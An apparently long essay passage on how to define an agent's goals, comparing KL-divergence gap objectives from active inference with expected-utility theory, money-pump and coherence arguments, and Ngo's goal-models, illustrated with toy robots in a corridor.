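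This mistake has some benefit, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar sequence learns where it leads. The agents without a route eventually discovered all six paths, while those with a route and a hard target settled on one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that found all six might cope better if a path were blocked, but did not test this.

Agents with a soft target and a route had a different problem. Their risk ended up between 2 and 4 for every sequence and didn't clearly separate the sequences that worked from those that didn't. A soft target spreads its weight over several tiles, but each move in this grid has only one possible result, so an agent that knows the grid can't find a sequence whose forecast is spread out in the same way.

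### Why an agent that closes the gap will gamble

A target that gives some weight to second-best outcomes has a stranger effect on an agent that *can* spread its forecast. Because log(F/T) = log F − log T, we can split the divergence into two parts:

KL(F‖T) = Σ F(x) log F(x) − Σ F(x) log T(x) = −H(F) − E_F[log T].

H(F) is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.693 for the toss of a fair coin. E_F[log T] is the average of log T over the outcomes that the agent forecasts. So to make the gap small, an agent has to make

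E_F[log T] + H(F)

large. The first term is an expected utility, with log T as the utility function. The second is a bonus for not knowing what will happen.

Take the target (0.8, 0.2) again, and call the charger success and the window failure.

| Chance of success | Expected log T | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
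| 0% | −1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |

An agent that minimises the gap prefers a gamble that fails one time in five to a certain success, and is indifferent between a certain success and a coin toss. An agent that maximises expected log T takes the certain success, which scores −0.223, over the one-in-five gamble, which scores −0.500.

No utility function would make an expected-utility maximiser copy the gambler. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 times the utility of success plus 0.2 times the utility of failure, and an average of two numbers can't be higher than both. So the maximiser can be indifferent between the gamble, certain success and certain failure, but it can't strictly prefer the gamble to both of the others. The gap-minimiser strictly prefers the gamble because the gamble has a gap of 0, while certain success has a gap of 0.223 and certain failure has a gap of 1.609. This preference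 violates the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call maximising expected log T an "evidence" objective and minimising the KL divergence a "divergence" objective. They regard the divergence objective's entropy bonus as an advantage. When an agent's observations depend on something hidden, part of their entropy is noise and the rest is information the agent would gain about the hidden thing. A divergence objective therefore gives the agent a reason to explore that an evidence objective doesn't.

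That is a good reason to want such a term in a learning agent. But the robot that gambles with its charger learns nothing useful from the gamble, since it already knows the odds. Adding an ambiguity term doesn't help either if the robot can see clearly where it ended up, because the ambiguity is then zero for both options.

Millidge and colleagues also use the divergence to explain probability matching. If one option pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people would earn the most by always choosing the first. In experiments, they often choose the second about 10 per cent of the time.

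A divergence objective produces probability matching only for some targets. If the target is to choose the two options in the ratio 90 to 10, matching closes the gap. But if people only want the money, and their target is a 0.99 probability of getting paid, always choosing the better option gives them a 90 per cent chance of payment and a gap of 0.14. Matching gives them an 82 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and a gap of 0.37. The explanation therefore needs a reason why people would have a target for their choices as well as for the money.

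A liking for variety probably doesn't justify the gamble. A person may want to spend four evenings in five at home and one out with friends, but they probably don't want to toss a weighted coin every evening, since the coin could keep them at home for a month. They want a varied week, and an expected-utility maximiser can want that too if its utility function applies to whole weeks.

A gap-minimiser becomes harder to distinguish from an expected-utility maximiser as its target gets sharper. With a target of (0.999, 0.001), a certain success leaves a gap of only 0.001, so the agent has almost nothing to gain from gambling. If we convert utilities into a target by making T proportional to e^u, doubling all the utilities also sharpens the target, and (0.8, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.94, 0.06). The doubling makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser, but the gap-minimiser now wants to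 fail about 6 per cent of the time instead of 20.

### Utility as a short description

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) reaches the same formula through coding theory. An efficient code uses short strings for common things and longer ones for rare things, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter e. A code designed for outcomes distributed according to T needs −log₂ T(x) bits to describe an outcome x. For our target, this is 0.32 bits for success and 2.32 bits for failure.

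An agent that maximises expected log T is therefore trying to make the world cheap to describe in this code. A certain success costs 0.32 bits and the 80/20 gamble costs 0.72 on average. Measured in bits, the average cost is always

H(F) + KL(F‖T).

An expected-utility maximiser therefore prefers both a small gap and a predictable world. If its actions don't affect the entropy, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the gap.

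The essay then shows how to make the entropy the same for every option by describing the world in more detail. Suppose a wheel of fortune spins regardless of what the robot does, and comes up green 80 per cent of the time and red 20 per cent. The robot can ignore the wheel and go to the charger, or it can go to the charger on green and the window on red. An outcome now includes the place where the robot ends up and the colour of the wheel. The robot doesn't care about the colour, so its target splits the weight of each place equally between green and red.

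On this description, both options have an entropy of 0.500, because the wheel is equally unpredictable in each. The gap is 0.416 for the certain success and 0.693 for the gamble. The gap-minimiser now chooses the certain success, whose gap is smaller by 0.277, which equals the difference in expected log T.

So an agent with the same wants makes opposite choices depending on whether our description includes the wheel. This is a serious problem for defining the gap as the divergence, because it seems wrong for a goal to depend on how much irrelevant detail we include. It is also hard to say which description is correct. Amir and colleagues group experiences into one state when the agent doesn't care about the difference between them. By that rule we should leave out the wheel, but this brings back the gambling robot. Expected utility is the same under both descriptions.

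Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, remove the entropy bonus in another way. They multiply the target by the agent's own forecast F, so that F appears on both sides of the divergence and cancels, leaving ordinary expected reward. But the target then changes whenever the agent considers a different plan, which makes it hard to see the target as a description of what the agent wanted all along.

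### Wanting to see a green light

So far the robot has known exactly where it was. Suppose instead that it has to rely on an indicator light, which is green 60 per cent of the time when the robot is at the charger and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. We could give the robot a target for where it is or for what the light shows.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show that these two targets may not fit together. Suppose the robot wants to see green 80 per cent of the time. If c is the probability of being at the charger, we need

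0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.8,

and the solution is c = 2. The robot would have to be at the charger with a probability of 200 per cent and elsewhere with a probability of −100 per cent. Even a robot that never left its charger would see green only 60 per cent of the time. If the agent's preferences about the light have to follow from its preferences about where it is, the only permitted targets are those between 40 and 60 per cent green.

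The restriction doesn't apply to a robot that has preferences only about the light. It would go to the charger, see green 60 per cent of the time and still have a gap of 0.105 that it could never close. A definition of goals should allow for targets that an agent can't reach, as we saw with the charger that someone took out of the building.

It also matters which of the two gaps the robot measures. Its target for places is (0.8, 0.2) as before, which implies a target of 56 per cent green. The gap in places is 0.223 if the robot is certainly at the charger and 1.609 if it is certainly at the window. The corresponding gaps in colours are 0.003 and 0.052. A robot that measured only the gap in colours would have little reason to move.

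Champion and colleagues prove that, with matching targets like these, the gap in states is never smaller than the gap in observations. They leave open whether using one gap instead of the other would change how agents behave. They consider preferences about states safer, because these never conflict with the sensor. But when a neural network learns its own internal states, engineers may not know which state corresponds to being at the charger, so specifying what the agent should observe is more practical.

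Champion and colleagues also insist on a more basic distinction between what an agent prefers to observe and what its world model predicts it will observe. Some earlier work on active inference used P(o), the probability of an observation, for both and treated them as the same. Champion and colleagues represent the preferences as a separate distribution outside the world model.

An appendix by Champion and colleagues shows the problem with equating the conclusions an agent draws from its beliefs with those it would draw from its targets. Suppose a robot thinks the probability that it is at its charger is 0.5, wants that probability to be 0.8, and sees a green light. If Bayes's rule raises the probability to 0.6 starting from the robot's belief, it gives 0.86 starting from the target. A theory that treats these two results as equal also requires the starting probabilities to be equal, so the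 robot's belief must already match its target. Champion and colleagues add that more recent presentations of active inference avoid this assumption.

### Changing one's mind instead of the world

A robot that believed whatever it wanted would have no gap between its predicted and preferred outcomes. It could stand by the window with an empty battery, forecast an 80 per cent chance of being at the charger, and so match its target. Any definition that explains action by a difference between two representations has to explain why agents don't always close the gap by wishful thinking.

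In active inference, agents form their beliefs by minimising a different quantity, variational free energy. This measures how badly the agent's beliefs explain its observations, plus how far those beliefs have moved from its earlier ones. Champion and colleagues' definition contains no preferences, so the robot's target can affect its forecast only by affecting what it plans to do. Torresan and colleagues add that choosing low-risk plans leads an agent to its goal only to the extent that its beliefs reflect how the environment works.

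The agents in the grid had a fault similar to wishful thinking. The formula scored an unfamiliar sequence better because the agents had no idea where it would take them, not because they believed it would take them to the goal.

Hafner and colleagues use a single divergence for both perception and action. It compares the actual distribution of everything in the system, including the agent's inputs and beliefs, with one target distribution that both models the world and expresses the agent's preferences. The agent reduces the divergence through perception, which fits its beliefs to the world, and through action, which changes the world to fit its beliefs.

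Two features of the framework keep the agent's preferences out of its beliefs. The agent can't change its past inputs, so its beliefs about the past have to fit them. And Hafner and colleagues add task rewards through a factor that affects which inputs the agent prefers but not which hidden states it infers. They also warn against assuming that future inputs will follow the target if the agent can influence them, because an agent that assumed this would have no need to intervene.

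Belief and desire can use the same formula, but there must also be a rule for which quantities each process may change, because KL divergence measures the gap without specifying who should close it or how. Philosophers call this difference between the processes direction of fit.

### The dark room

Another objection is that an agent could close the gap by choosing dull surroundings. Friston's free energy principle, from which active inference developed, describes living things as keeping their surprise low. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, so less likely observations are more surprising. If low surprise were all an animal wanted, it could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes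 from this that there is more to life than keeping surprise low.

The standard reply is that whether a dark room is surprising depends on the agent. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the objection rests on confusing varied experiences with experiences that are unlikely under a particular agent's model. That model includes inherited beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration. Most agents would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, so they avoid it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point using the preferences in the formula for expected free energy, and notes that a bat might not mind the dark room.

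If a person's target T gives a weight of 0.05 to spending the evening in the dark, then a plan to do so has a gap of −log 0.05 = 3.0. An agent that only wanted predictable inputs would be content to stay there, because the entropy is zero. The person goes outside because T gives the dark evening a low weight.

This answers the objection to the formula, but it relies on the target to do so. Saying that people "expect" not to be in dark rooms uses the word in an unusual sense. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell expects, in the ordinary sense, to wake up there tomorrow, and still wants to get out. If experience updated the prisoner's whole model, darkness would stop being surprising and the wish to leave would fade. For the reply to work, some part of the model must stay the same despite the evidence, and that part functions like a desire.

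Torresan and colleagues come to a similar conclusion from the engineering side. They write that minimising free energy doesn't by itself make an agent goal-directed. Someone has to specify the agent's preferences, a task they compare to designing a reward function.

Da Costa and colleagues try to derive the agent's preferences from physics instead. They begin with the probabilities of what will happen to the agent and its surroundings, given the past. If we also take the agent's next actions as given, these probabilities are its predictions, and if we don't, they are its preferences. So an agent prefers what is likely to happen to it given the past alone.

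Defining an agent's preferred outcomes as the ones it reliably reaches leaves no room for failure. A robot that reliably gets stuck at a locked door would, on this definition, prefer to be stuck there. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that any system that has settled into stable behaviour can trivially be described as minimizing KL divergence if we choose whatever it does as its target. To explain behaviour, we need to identify the target without inferring it from the outcome. Expected utility faces a version of this triviality objection too.

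### Can a desire be a prediction?

The reply to the dark room problem turns desires into a special kind of expectation. Some supporters of predictive theories of the brain accept this and do without separate desires. The philosopher Andy Clark called this view a "desert landscape", in which there are expectations but no goals or rewards as such.

The idea is most plausible for simple movements. On this account, when you reach for a cup, your brain predicts that your hand is already there, but your senses indicate that it isn't. The brain could correct the prediction, as it does in perception, or it could give the sensory evidence little weight and let the muscles make the prediction come true. Researchers call the weight given to a prediction or to sensory evidence its "precision". The higher a prediction's precision, the less the brain revises it to fit the evidence, so it works less like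 a belief and more like a desire.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that such theories leave important parts of behaviour unexplained. It distinguishes belief-like representations, which define which states of the world are most probable, from desire-like ones, which define which are most valuable. Heyes had earlier helped to develop the two tests for whether a rat's lever press depends on both a belief and a desire.

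*Active inference and speech motor control*, a paper on how people control their speech, explains the main objection to treating desires as predictions. Giving a prediction more weight means giving the senses less, so one prediction can work as a belief or as a desire, but not as both at once. Yet a football fan can give her team a 10 per cent chance of winning and still want a win more than anything. A single probability for the result can't represent both her belief and her desire.

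If your brain ignored signals about where your hand was as you reached for a cup, you couldn't correct the movement on the way. People do make such corrections, so they must keep track of where the hand is and where it should be at the same time. This is a good argument that reaching needs two representations, but it is less clear that it rules out both being predictions, one of which follows the evidence while the other resists it.

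Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the dark room is a serious problem for theories that explain motivation by prediction alone. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, answer this kind of worry by giving some predictions priority over others. They argue that these predictions, which they call "first priors", can motivate action as desires do. For instance, you might keep predicting that you will have enough water however thirsty you got, and you would then have to find a drink to make the prediction true.

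Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer defend active inference by distinguishing its models of movement, which may not need desires, from its models of decisions, which contain terms for what an agent wants and how strongly it wants it. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, agree that the decision models separate an agent's beliefs, which are its current estimates of the state of the world, from its desires, which are its preferences about what to observe. They write that the "tension between these two drives policy selection", which is the gap definition in slightly different words.

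This seems right for decisions. The agents in the grid changed their forecasts as they learned where their moves led, while their targets stayed as the researchers had set them. If we call such a target a prediction, the agent never corrects it, however often it turns out to be wrong. Saying that the football fan predicts a win in this special sense doesn't help, because that prediction would still have to be a separate state from her ordinary prediction that the team will lose.

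Movements may be different, because a single state could both represent where the hand is going and send it there, much like Millikan's bee dance, which both describes and directs. The brain would still need a second representation of where the hand is now, but it might not need any other kind of goal to compare that with. Experimenters could look for such a state by shifting the cup during a reach, or by giving people false feedback about their hand's position, and checking whether the same brain activity follows both changes.

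## Goals as preferences and utility functions

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions has a utility function. The robot that preferred a gamble to a certain success broke one of these conditions. On this approach, a goal is a ranking of all possible outcomes, including those the agent wants to avoid.

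### Four conditions and a theorem

Suppose the corridor robot's day can end in three places. It prefers the charger to the window, and the window to the bottom of the stairs. A gamble assigns a probability to each place, and a certain outcome is a gamble that assigns one place a probability of 1. The four conditions, or axioms, apply to the robot's preferences among all such gambles.

Completeness means the robot can compare any two gambles. Given a choice between the window for certain and a coin toss between the charger and the stairs, it either prefers one or finds them equally good.

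Transitivity means, for example, that if the robot likes the charger at least as much as the window, and the window at least as much as the stairs, it likes the charger at least as much as the stairs.

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. The robot will give up the window for a chance of reaching the charger if the risk of the stairs is small enough, and will choose the window if the risk is large enough. A robot that refused any risk of the stairs, however small, would violate this axiom.

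Independence means that a preference between two options doesn't change when we mix both with the same third possibility in the same proportion. If the robot prefers the charger to the window, it should still prefer the charger when a coin toss will decide whether it gets its choice or is pushed down the stairs.

The gambling robot violates independence. It prefers the charger to the window. If we mix each option with an 80 per cent chance of the charger, the first becomes a certain charger and the second becomes the gamble that fails one time in five. By independence the robot should prefer the certain charger, but it preferred the gamble.

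The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. To find the robot's utility function, we assign the charger a utility of 1 and the stairs 0. We then offer the robot a choice between the window for certain and a gamble with probability p of the charger and 1 − p of the stairs, and raise p until the robot doesn't mind which it gets. If this happens at p = 0.6, the utility of the window is 0.6.

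Suppose the robot has to choose between two plans. Plan A leads to the charger or the window with equal probability, and plan B leads to the charger 70 per cent of the time and the stairs 30 per cent. The window is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the charger, so by independence we can replace it with that gamble. Plan A is then as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of the charger, with the stairs otherwise. Plan B gives only a 0.7 chance, so the robot prefers plan A. These two numbers are also the plans' expected utilities.

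The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If U is a utility function for the robot, so is

U′ = aU + b

for any positive a and any b. With a = 40 and b = −10, the charger is worth 30, the window 14 and the stairs −10. Plan A scores 22 and plan B 18, so the ranking is the same. Temperature scales work in the same way: Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, but they agree on which of two days was warmer.

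Only the ratios between differences in utility are fixed. On both scales, the step from the window up to the charger is two thirds as large as the step from the stairs up to the window. The theorem doesn't let us say that one outcome is twice as good as another, or that this robot wants its charger more than another robot does. A gap of zero means that the robot has reached its goal, but no particular utility value has that meaning.

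The theorem also doesn't specify how the robot computes its choices. The robot may store these numbers and multiply them by probabilities, or it may only choose as if it did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but a later theorem by Leonard Savage derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

### What a ranking adds and leaves out

The robot's utility function doesn't include its current position. That position affects which outcomes the robot can bring about, but the window is worth 0.6 whether the robot is next to it or in another building. Because this definition of a goal doesn't include a current state, it involves no gap between the current state and a desired one.

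We could define a gap as how far each outcome's utility falls below that of the best outcome, which would put the window 0.4 below the charger. This would explain nothing new, because the plan with the smallest expected gap is always the plan with the largest expected utility. Some rankings also have no best outcome to measure from. For example, an investor who always prefers more money can have a utility function, but no sum is the best one.

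Unlike a single desired state, a ranking distinguishes between outcomes that fall short of the goal. If the robot's target is to be at the charger, ending up by the window and ending up on the stairs count equally as failures. If it also ranks the window above the stairs, it has a reason to avoid the stairs even when it can't reach the charger. Distance to the target is a poor substitute for a ranking because it measures how hard it would be to get from a place to the charger, not how good it would be to end up in that place. The top of the stairs may be one step from the charger and still be the worst place in the building to lose power.

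Ranking outcomes is also not enough when an action might fail. Suppose a Mars rover has time for one trip, with a 60 per cent chance of reaching a canyon or a 95 per cent chance of reaching a rock. It prefers the canyon, but where it should go depends on how much more the canyon is worth. If the canyon is worth 10, the rock 6 and failure 0, the canyon trip has the higher expected utility, at 6 against 5.7. If the rock is worth 7 instead, the rock trip has the higher expected utility, at 6.65 against 6.

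The rover may also have to trade one aim against another. Say it can visit both places if it lets its battery fall to 29 per cent, just below its limit of 30. Two separate targets produce two separate gaps, and neither of them shows whether a second visit is worth one per cent of battery. A utility function has to settle this, because it ranks whole outcomes. (A target distribution can do some of this work too, since the logarithms of its weights can serve as utilities.)

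### Losing money in a circle

Few people have preferences that satisfy all four axioms, so it isn't obvious why a definition of goals should require them. The usual argument is that an agent that violates them can be led through a series of trades that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a money pump. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If the agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, each trade looks like an improvement, but after all three it has an apple again and is three pence poorer.

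Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI systems won't let anyone exploit them in this way, so they will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Bales thinks this argument fails but a weaker one may survive.

One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. A robot that refuses any risk of falling down the stairs might use 1 per cent of its battery to remove a 10 per cent chance of falling, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-million chance. That may be unwise, but the robot gets a little more safety each time, so it never takes a guaranteed loss.

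It is also unclear how hard a capable system would try to avoid money pumps. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of circular preferences that the fruit trader had. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Such boards survive in competitive markets, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit them or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

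Bales adds that people who want to take advantage of someone mostly lie or make threats, which also works on victims with perfectly consistent preferences. Keeping preferences consistent over very detailed outcomes also takes a lot of computation that a system could use for something else. He concludes that the argument supports at most a tendency for more capable systems to approximate expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them.

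Training, like a swindler, can push an agent away from circular preferences. If engineers reward a robot for reaching its charger quickly, walking in a circle lowers its reward, so training will tend to remove that behaviour. But this works only for circles that lower the reward, so training would do nothing about circular preferences between two colours of charger that earn the same number of points.

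### Options that an agent can't compare

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the theorems usually cited for this argument and finds that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and they place no limits on what the agent wants. The Complete Class Theorem is about avoiding policies that are never better and sometimes worse than another policy, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

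A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title is wrong, because the theorems exist and are about a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems reasonable anyway. The objection to the title is mostly about terminology. Completeness matters more, because an agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function and the best-developed money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

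An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses when it has to. If it chooses differently on different days, it may be indifferent between the options, or it may have no ranking of them. Thornley gives a test that distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will strictly prefer either pot as soon as we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when we add a dollar to the egg. If so, they have no ranking of the two, and their preferences are incomplete.

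Such a person looks easy to exploit. Suppose they have the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have. They might then swap the album for the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album to the egg either, and end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

Their preferences allow both trades but don't require them. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, they refuse to trade the album for the egg alone.

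Thornley proves that this rule never forces an agent to take the option it likes less, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out in advance what it will do later. The rule would exclude the better of two options only if that option were worse than something the agent had turned down earlier. The other option would then be worse still. An agent that could see this coming would not have turned down the earlier option.

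These are demanding assumptions for an agent in an unfamiliar world. Still, the argument shows that an agent can avoid this kind of loss without complete preferences. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an agent behaves, although he doesn't argue the point in detail. But the test with the extra dollar also tests behaviour, and an agent that fails it chooses differently from one with a utility function over eggs, albums and dollars.

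We could still describe the agent as having complete preferences over whole histories, but we could do the same for any behaviour. In this case, the agent would prefer "the album, after turning down the egg and a dollar" to "the egg, after turning down the egg and a dollar".

### Three robots that all maximise utility

Three robots start in cell 2 and have four steps each. The seeker goes right until it reaches cell 5 and then stays there. The pacer goes right on odd-numbered steps and left on even-numbered ones. The third robot has a flat battery and never moves.

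For each robot, we can write a utility function over histories that gives an agent one point for every step on which it acts as that robot's rule prescribes. The table shows how all three robots score.

| | Seeker's utility function | Pacer's utility function | Flat robot's utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pacer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Flat robot | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each robot gets the highest possible score on its own utility function, and any agent that departed from that robot's rule even once would score lower. So the robot with the flat battery maximises expected utility perfectly.

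The fruit trader can avoid circular preferences in the same way. As Bales notes, we can say that it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2 and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Getting a fruit at one time is a different outcome from getting the same fruit at another, so these preferences don't form a circle.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts the argument as sound, but holds that it overlooks an important connection between the axioms and goals.

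Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require such behaviour, which is compatible with a force that makes it more likely.

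Such a force would act on only some agents. A robot that usually heads for its charger but sometimes turns back halfway for no reason would reach the charger more often if it stopped turning back, so anything that makes it better at getting what it favours will make it more consistent. The pacer favours no outcome that it is failing to get, so nothing would push it towards the charger or anywhere else. The force may explain how an agent with a vague goal comes to pursue it more consistently, but it doesn't explain why the agent has a goal.

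Beliefs also make it hard to infer a utility function from behavior. The robot that walked to cell 5 after someone had moved its charger may have wanted the charger and been wrong about where it was, or it may only have wanted to be in cell 5. It may also have known where the charger was and wanted to get as far away from it as possible. All three combinations of belief and utility function fit the whole walk, and all three utility functions are ordinary.

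### The same trick with targets

The gap definition has the same problem if we can choose the target after watching the behaviour. In the long run, the pacer spends half its time in cell 2 and half in cell 3. If we give it a target distribution with a weight of 0.5 on each of those cells, its forecast matches its target and the gap is zero. The flat robot's gap is also zero if we put all the weight on cell 2. Even a stone at the bottom of a valley has a gap of zero if we choose the bottom as its target.

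Both definitions can answer the triviality objection by adding a requirement about what is inside the agent. The gap definition could require something that plays the role of a target, which the flat robot may lack. The utility definition could require the agent to store a utility function and use it to choose. These requirements rule out the stone, but they also rule out any agent whose goal is only implicit in its behaviour. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer one definition to the other.

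Another remedy is to limit what a utility function or target can depend on. If the robots' utilities depended only on where they ended up and how much battery they had left, with more battery always better, the pacer would no longer be maximising any allowed utility function. After four steps it is back in cell 2 with less battery than if it had stayed there.

This limit is too strict, because some goals are about histories. The rover's goal is to keep its battery from ever falling below 30 per cent, and we can't tell from its final charge whether it succeeded. Someone who wants coffee on the way to the park cares about the route. Forbidding utilities that depend on actions wouldn't work either, since a dancer's goal is to perform certain movements.

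An example from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, helps show that finer descriptions can also be reasonable. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and they form a joint agent whose utility is a weighted average of theirs. With ten slices and a weight of 0.6 on Alice, giving her everything scores 6, an equal split scores 5 and giving Bob everything scores 4, so Alice gets all the cake. With equal weights, every division scores 5 and the joint agent is indifferent between them. A coin toss for the whole cake also scores 5, so the agent can never prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

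Many people would prefer the toss because it is fair. We can represent this preference in utility theory by treating "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the cake because someone favoured her" as different outcomes. Formally, this is the same as treating the fruit trader's apples at different times as different outcomes. It is more convincing for the cake because we already know that people care about fairness, whereas we invented the trader's changing tastes to fit its trades.

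A more promising requirement is that attributing a goal to an agent should help us predict behaviour beyond what we used to infer the goal. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses equally well. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program plays terribly. Assuming the goal of winning therefore lets us predict how the first program will play the new game, but not how the second will.

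*Two Tales of AI Takeover* similarly compares a rat with an infected ant. The rat still reaches the food after experimenters change its surroundings. Over a day, different parts of the infected ant's behaviour work against each other, so treating it as having one aim would make it harder to predict.

We can test the pacer this way by moving it to cell 5. If its target were to divide its time between cells 2 and 3, it would go back to them. Instead it walks into the wall and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, so the target that fit all its past behavior doesn't predict its new behavior.

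The utility function that rewards the pacer for following its rule does pass the test, because the rule also covers what the pacer does in cell 5. But it predicts the behaviour only by repeating the rule, and it is slightly longer than the rule. By contrast, if the seeker goes to its charger wherever the charger is, "Be at the charger" plus a map replaces a table of 25 moves. In a corridor of 50 cells, it would replace a table of 2,500.

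Bales likewise suggests that we might expect advanced systems to have fairly simple utility functions, which would make the theory informative again. But he notes that we must know something substantial about what these systems want before we can learn anything from the theory. Shah admits that he can't say in theory what separates human well-being, which should count as a goal, from a rule such as choosing actions whose names begin with the letter A. Simplicity doesn't separate them, since the rule is very simple. The rule is less useful for prediction if an action's name has nothing to do with its effects, because we then can't use it to work out what the agent will bring about.

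### Global but shallow, local but deep

Ngo would rather replace utility functions than restrict them. In *On Goal-Models*, he points out that goal-models, his name for targets, let us talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving towards a goal. He thinks neither idea makes sense for a utility function.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function has to give a number to every possible state of the world, so the standard examples depend on a few simple features found in almost any state, such as how much of each good someone consumes. An architect's idea of a great cathedral, by contrast, includes how each part fits with the others, and we can't reduce it to a score for the windows plus a score for the roof. But it may not include any way to rank a hundred mediocre cathedrals. An architect asked to choose between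 some chance of one building and a different chance of another might feel that this was the wrong question. Ngo thinks that great architects are great partly because they won't compromise.

Ngo's other example is a rocket locked on to a target. It keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, like the feedback loops that hold a room at 20 degrees. It doesn't work out how bad a miss to the left or right would be. Ngo asks whether intelligent agents steer in a similar way through spaces with many more dimensions.

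He describes the idea as inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is. He also accepts that steering isn't enough for distant goals. A rocket first needs a target, and a musician has to pick an instrument before practising it. The student who wanted to run a major company had to judge which plan was most likely to succeed, and utility theory describes this kind of comparison.

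Ngo suggests that even these choices may come from a control process in which people try to maintain a self-image, such as "I'm a good person", and choose goals and plans that fit it. When a reader asked where these identities come from, the answer in the comments was that they fit earlier identities and ultimately trace back to what the brain once rewarded. So identities, like the hierarchy of feedback loops, depend on a first standard that comes from outside them.

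Another commenter on *On Goal-Models* objects that the student is controlling rather than selecting, in Abram Demski's sense of the words, because the student gets only one career. An example of real selection would be a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best. If that is right, control extends further than Ngo claimed, but the student still has to compare careers and judge which look more promising without trying them.

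One comment is about what happens to a goal when an agent's concepts change. Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but pick it out in different ways. The commenter thinks a utility function is like a table of each outcome's value, while a goal-model is more like a program that calculates those values, and so also contains some information about why the outcomes have them.

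Suppose someone replaces all the chargers in the building with floor pads that charge robots without a plug. A robot whose utility function assigns 1 to being at a charger and 0 to everything else now assigns 0 to every outcome it can reach. If its goal-model also represents the charger as the thing that fills its battery, it can transfer the goal to the pads.

This is an advantage of a richer goal, but a utility function can have it too. A robot whose utility depended on its battery level would still go to the pads. The commenter allows that simple examples like this one may not require a goal-model. In harder cases, the mistaken concept is the one the agent cared about most, and there may be no simpler quantity behind it that utility could depend on instead. Ngo has similarly complained that expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, even though agents build both from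 the same concepts and a change in the concepts changes both.

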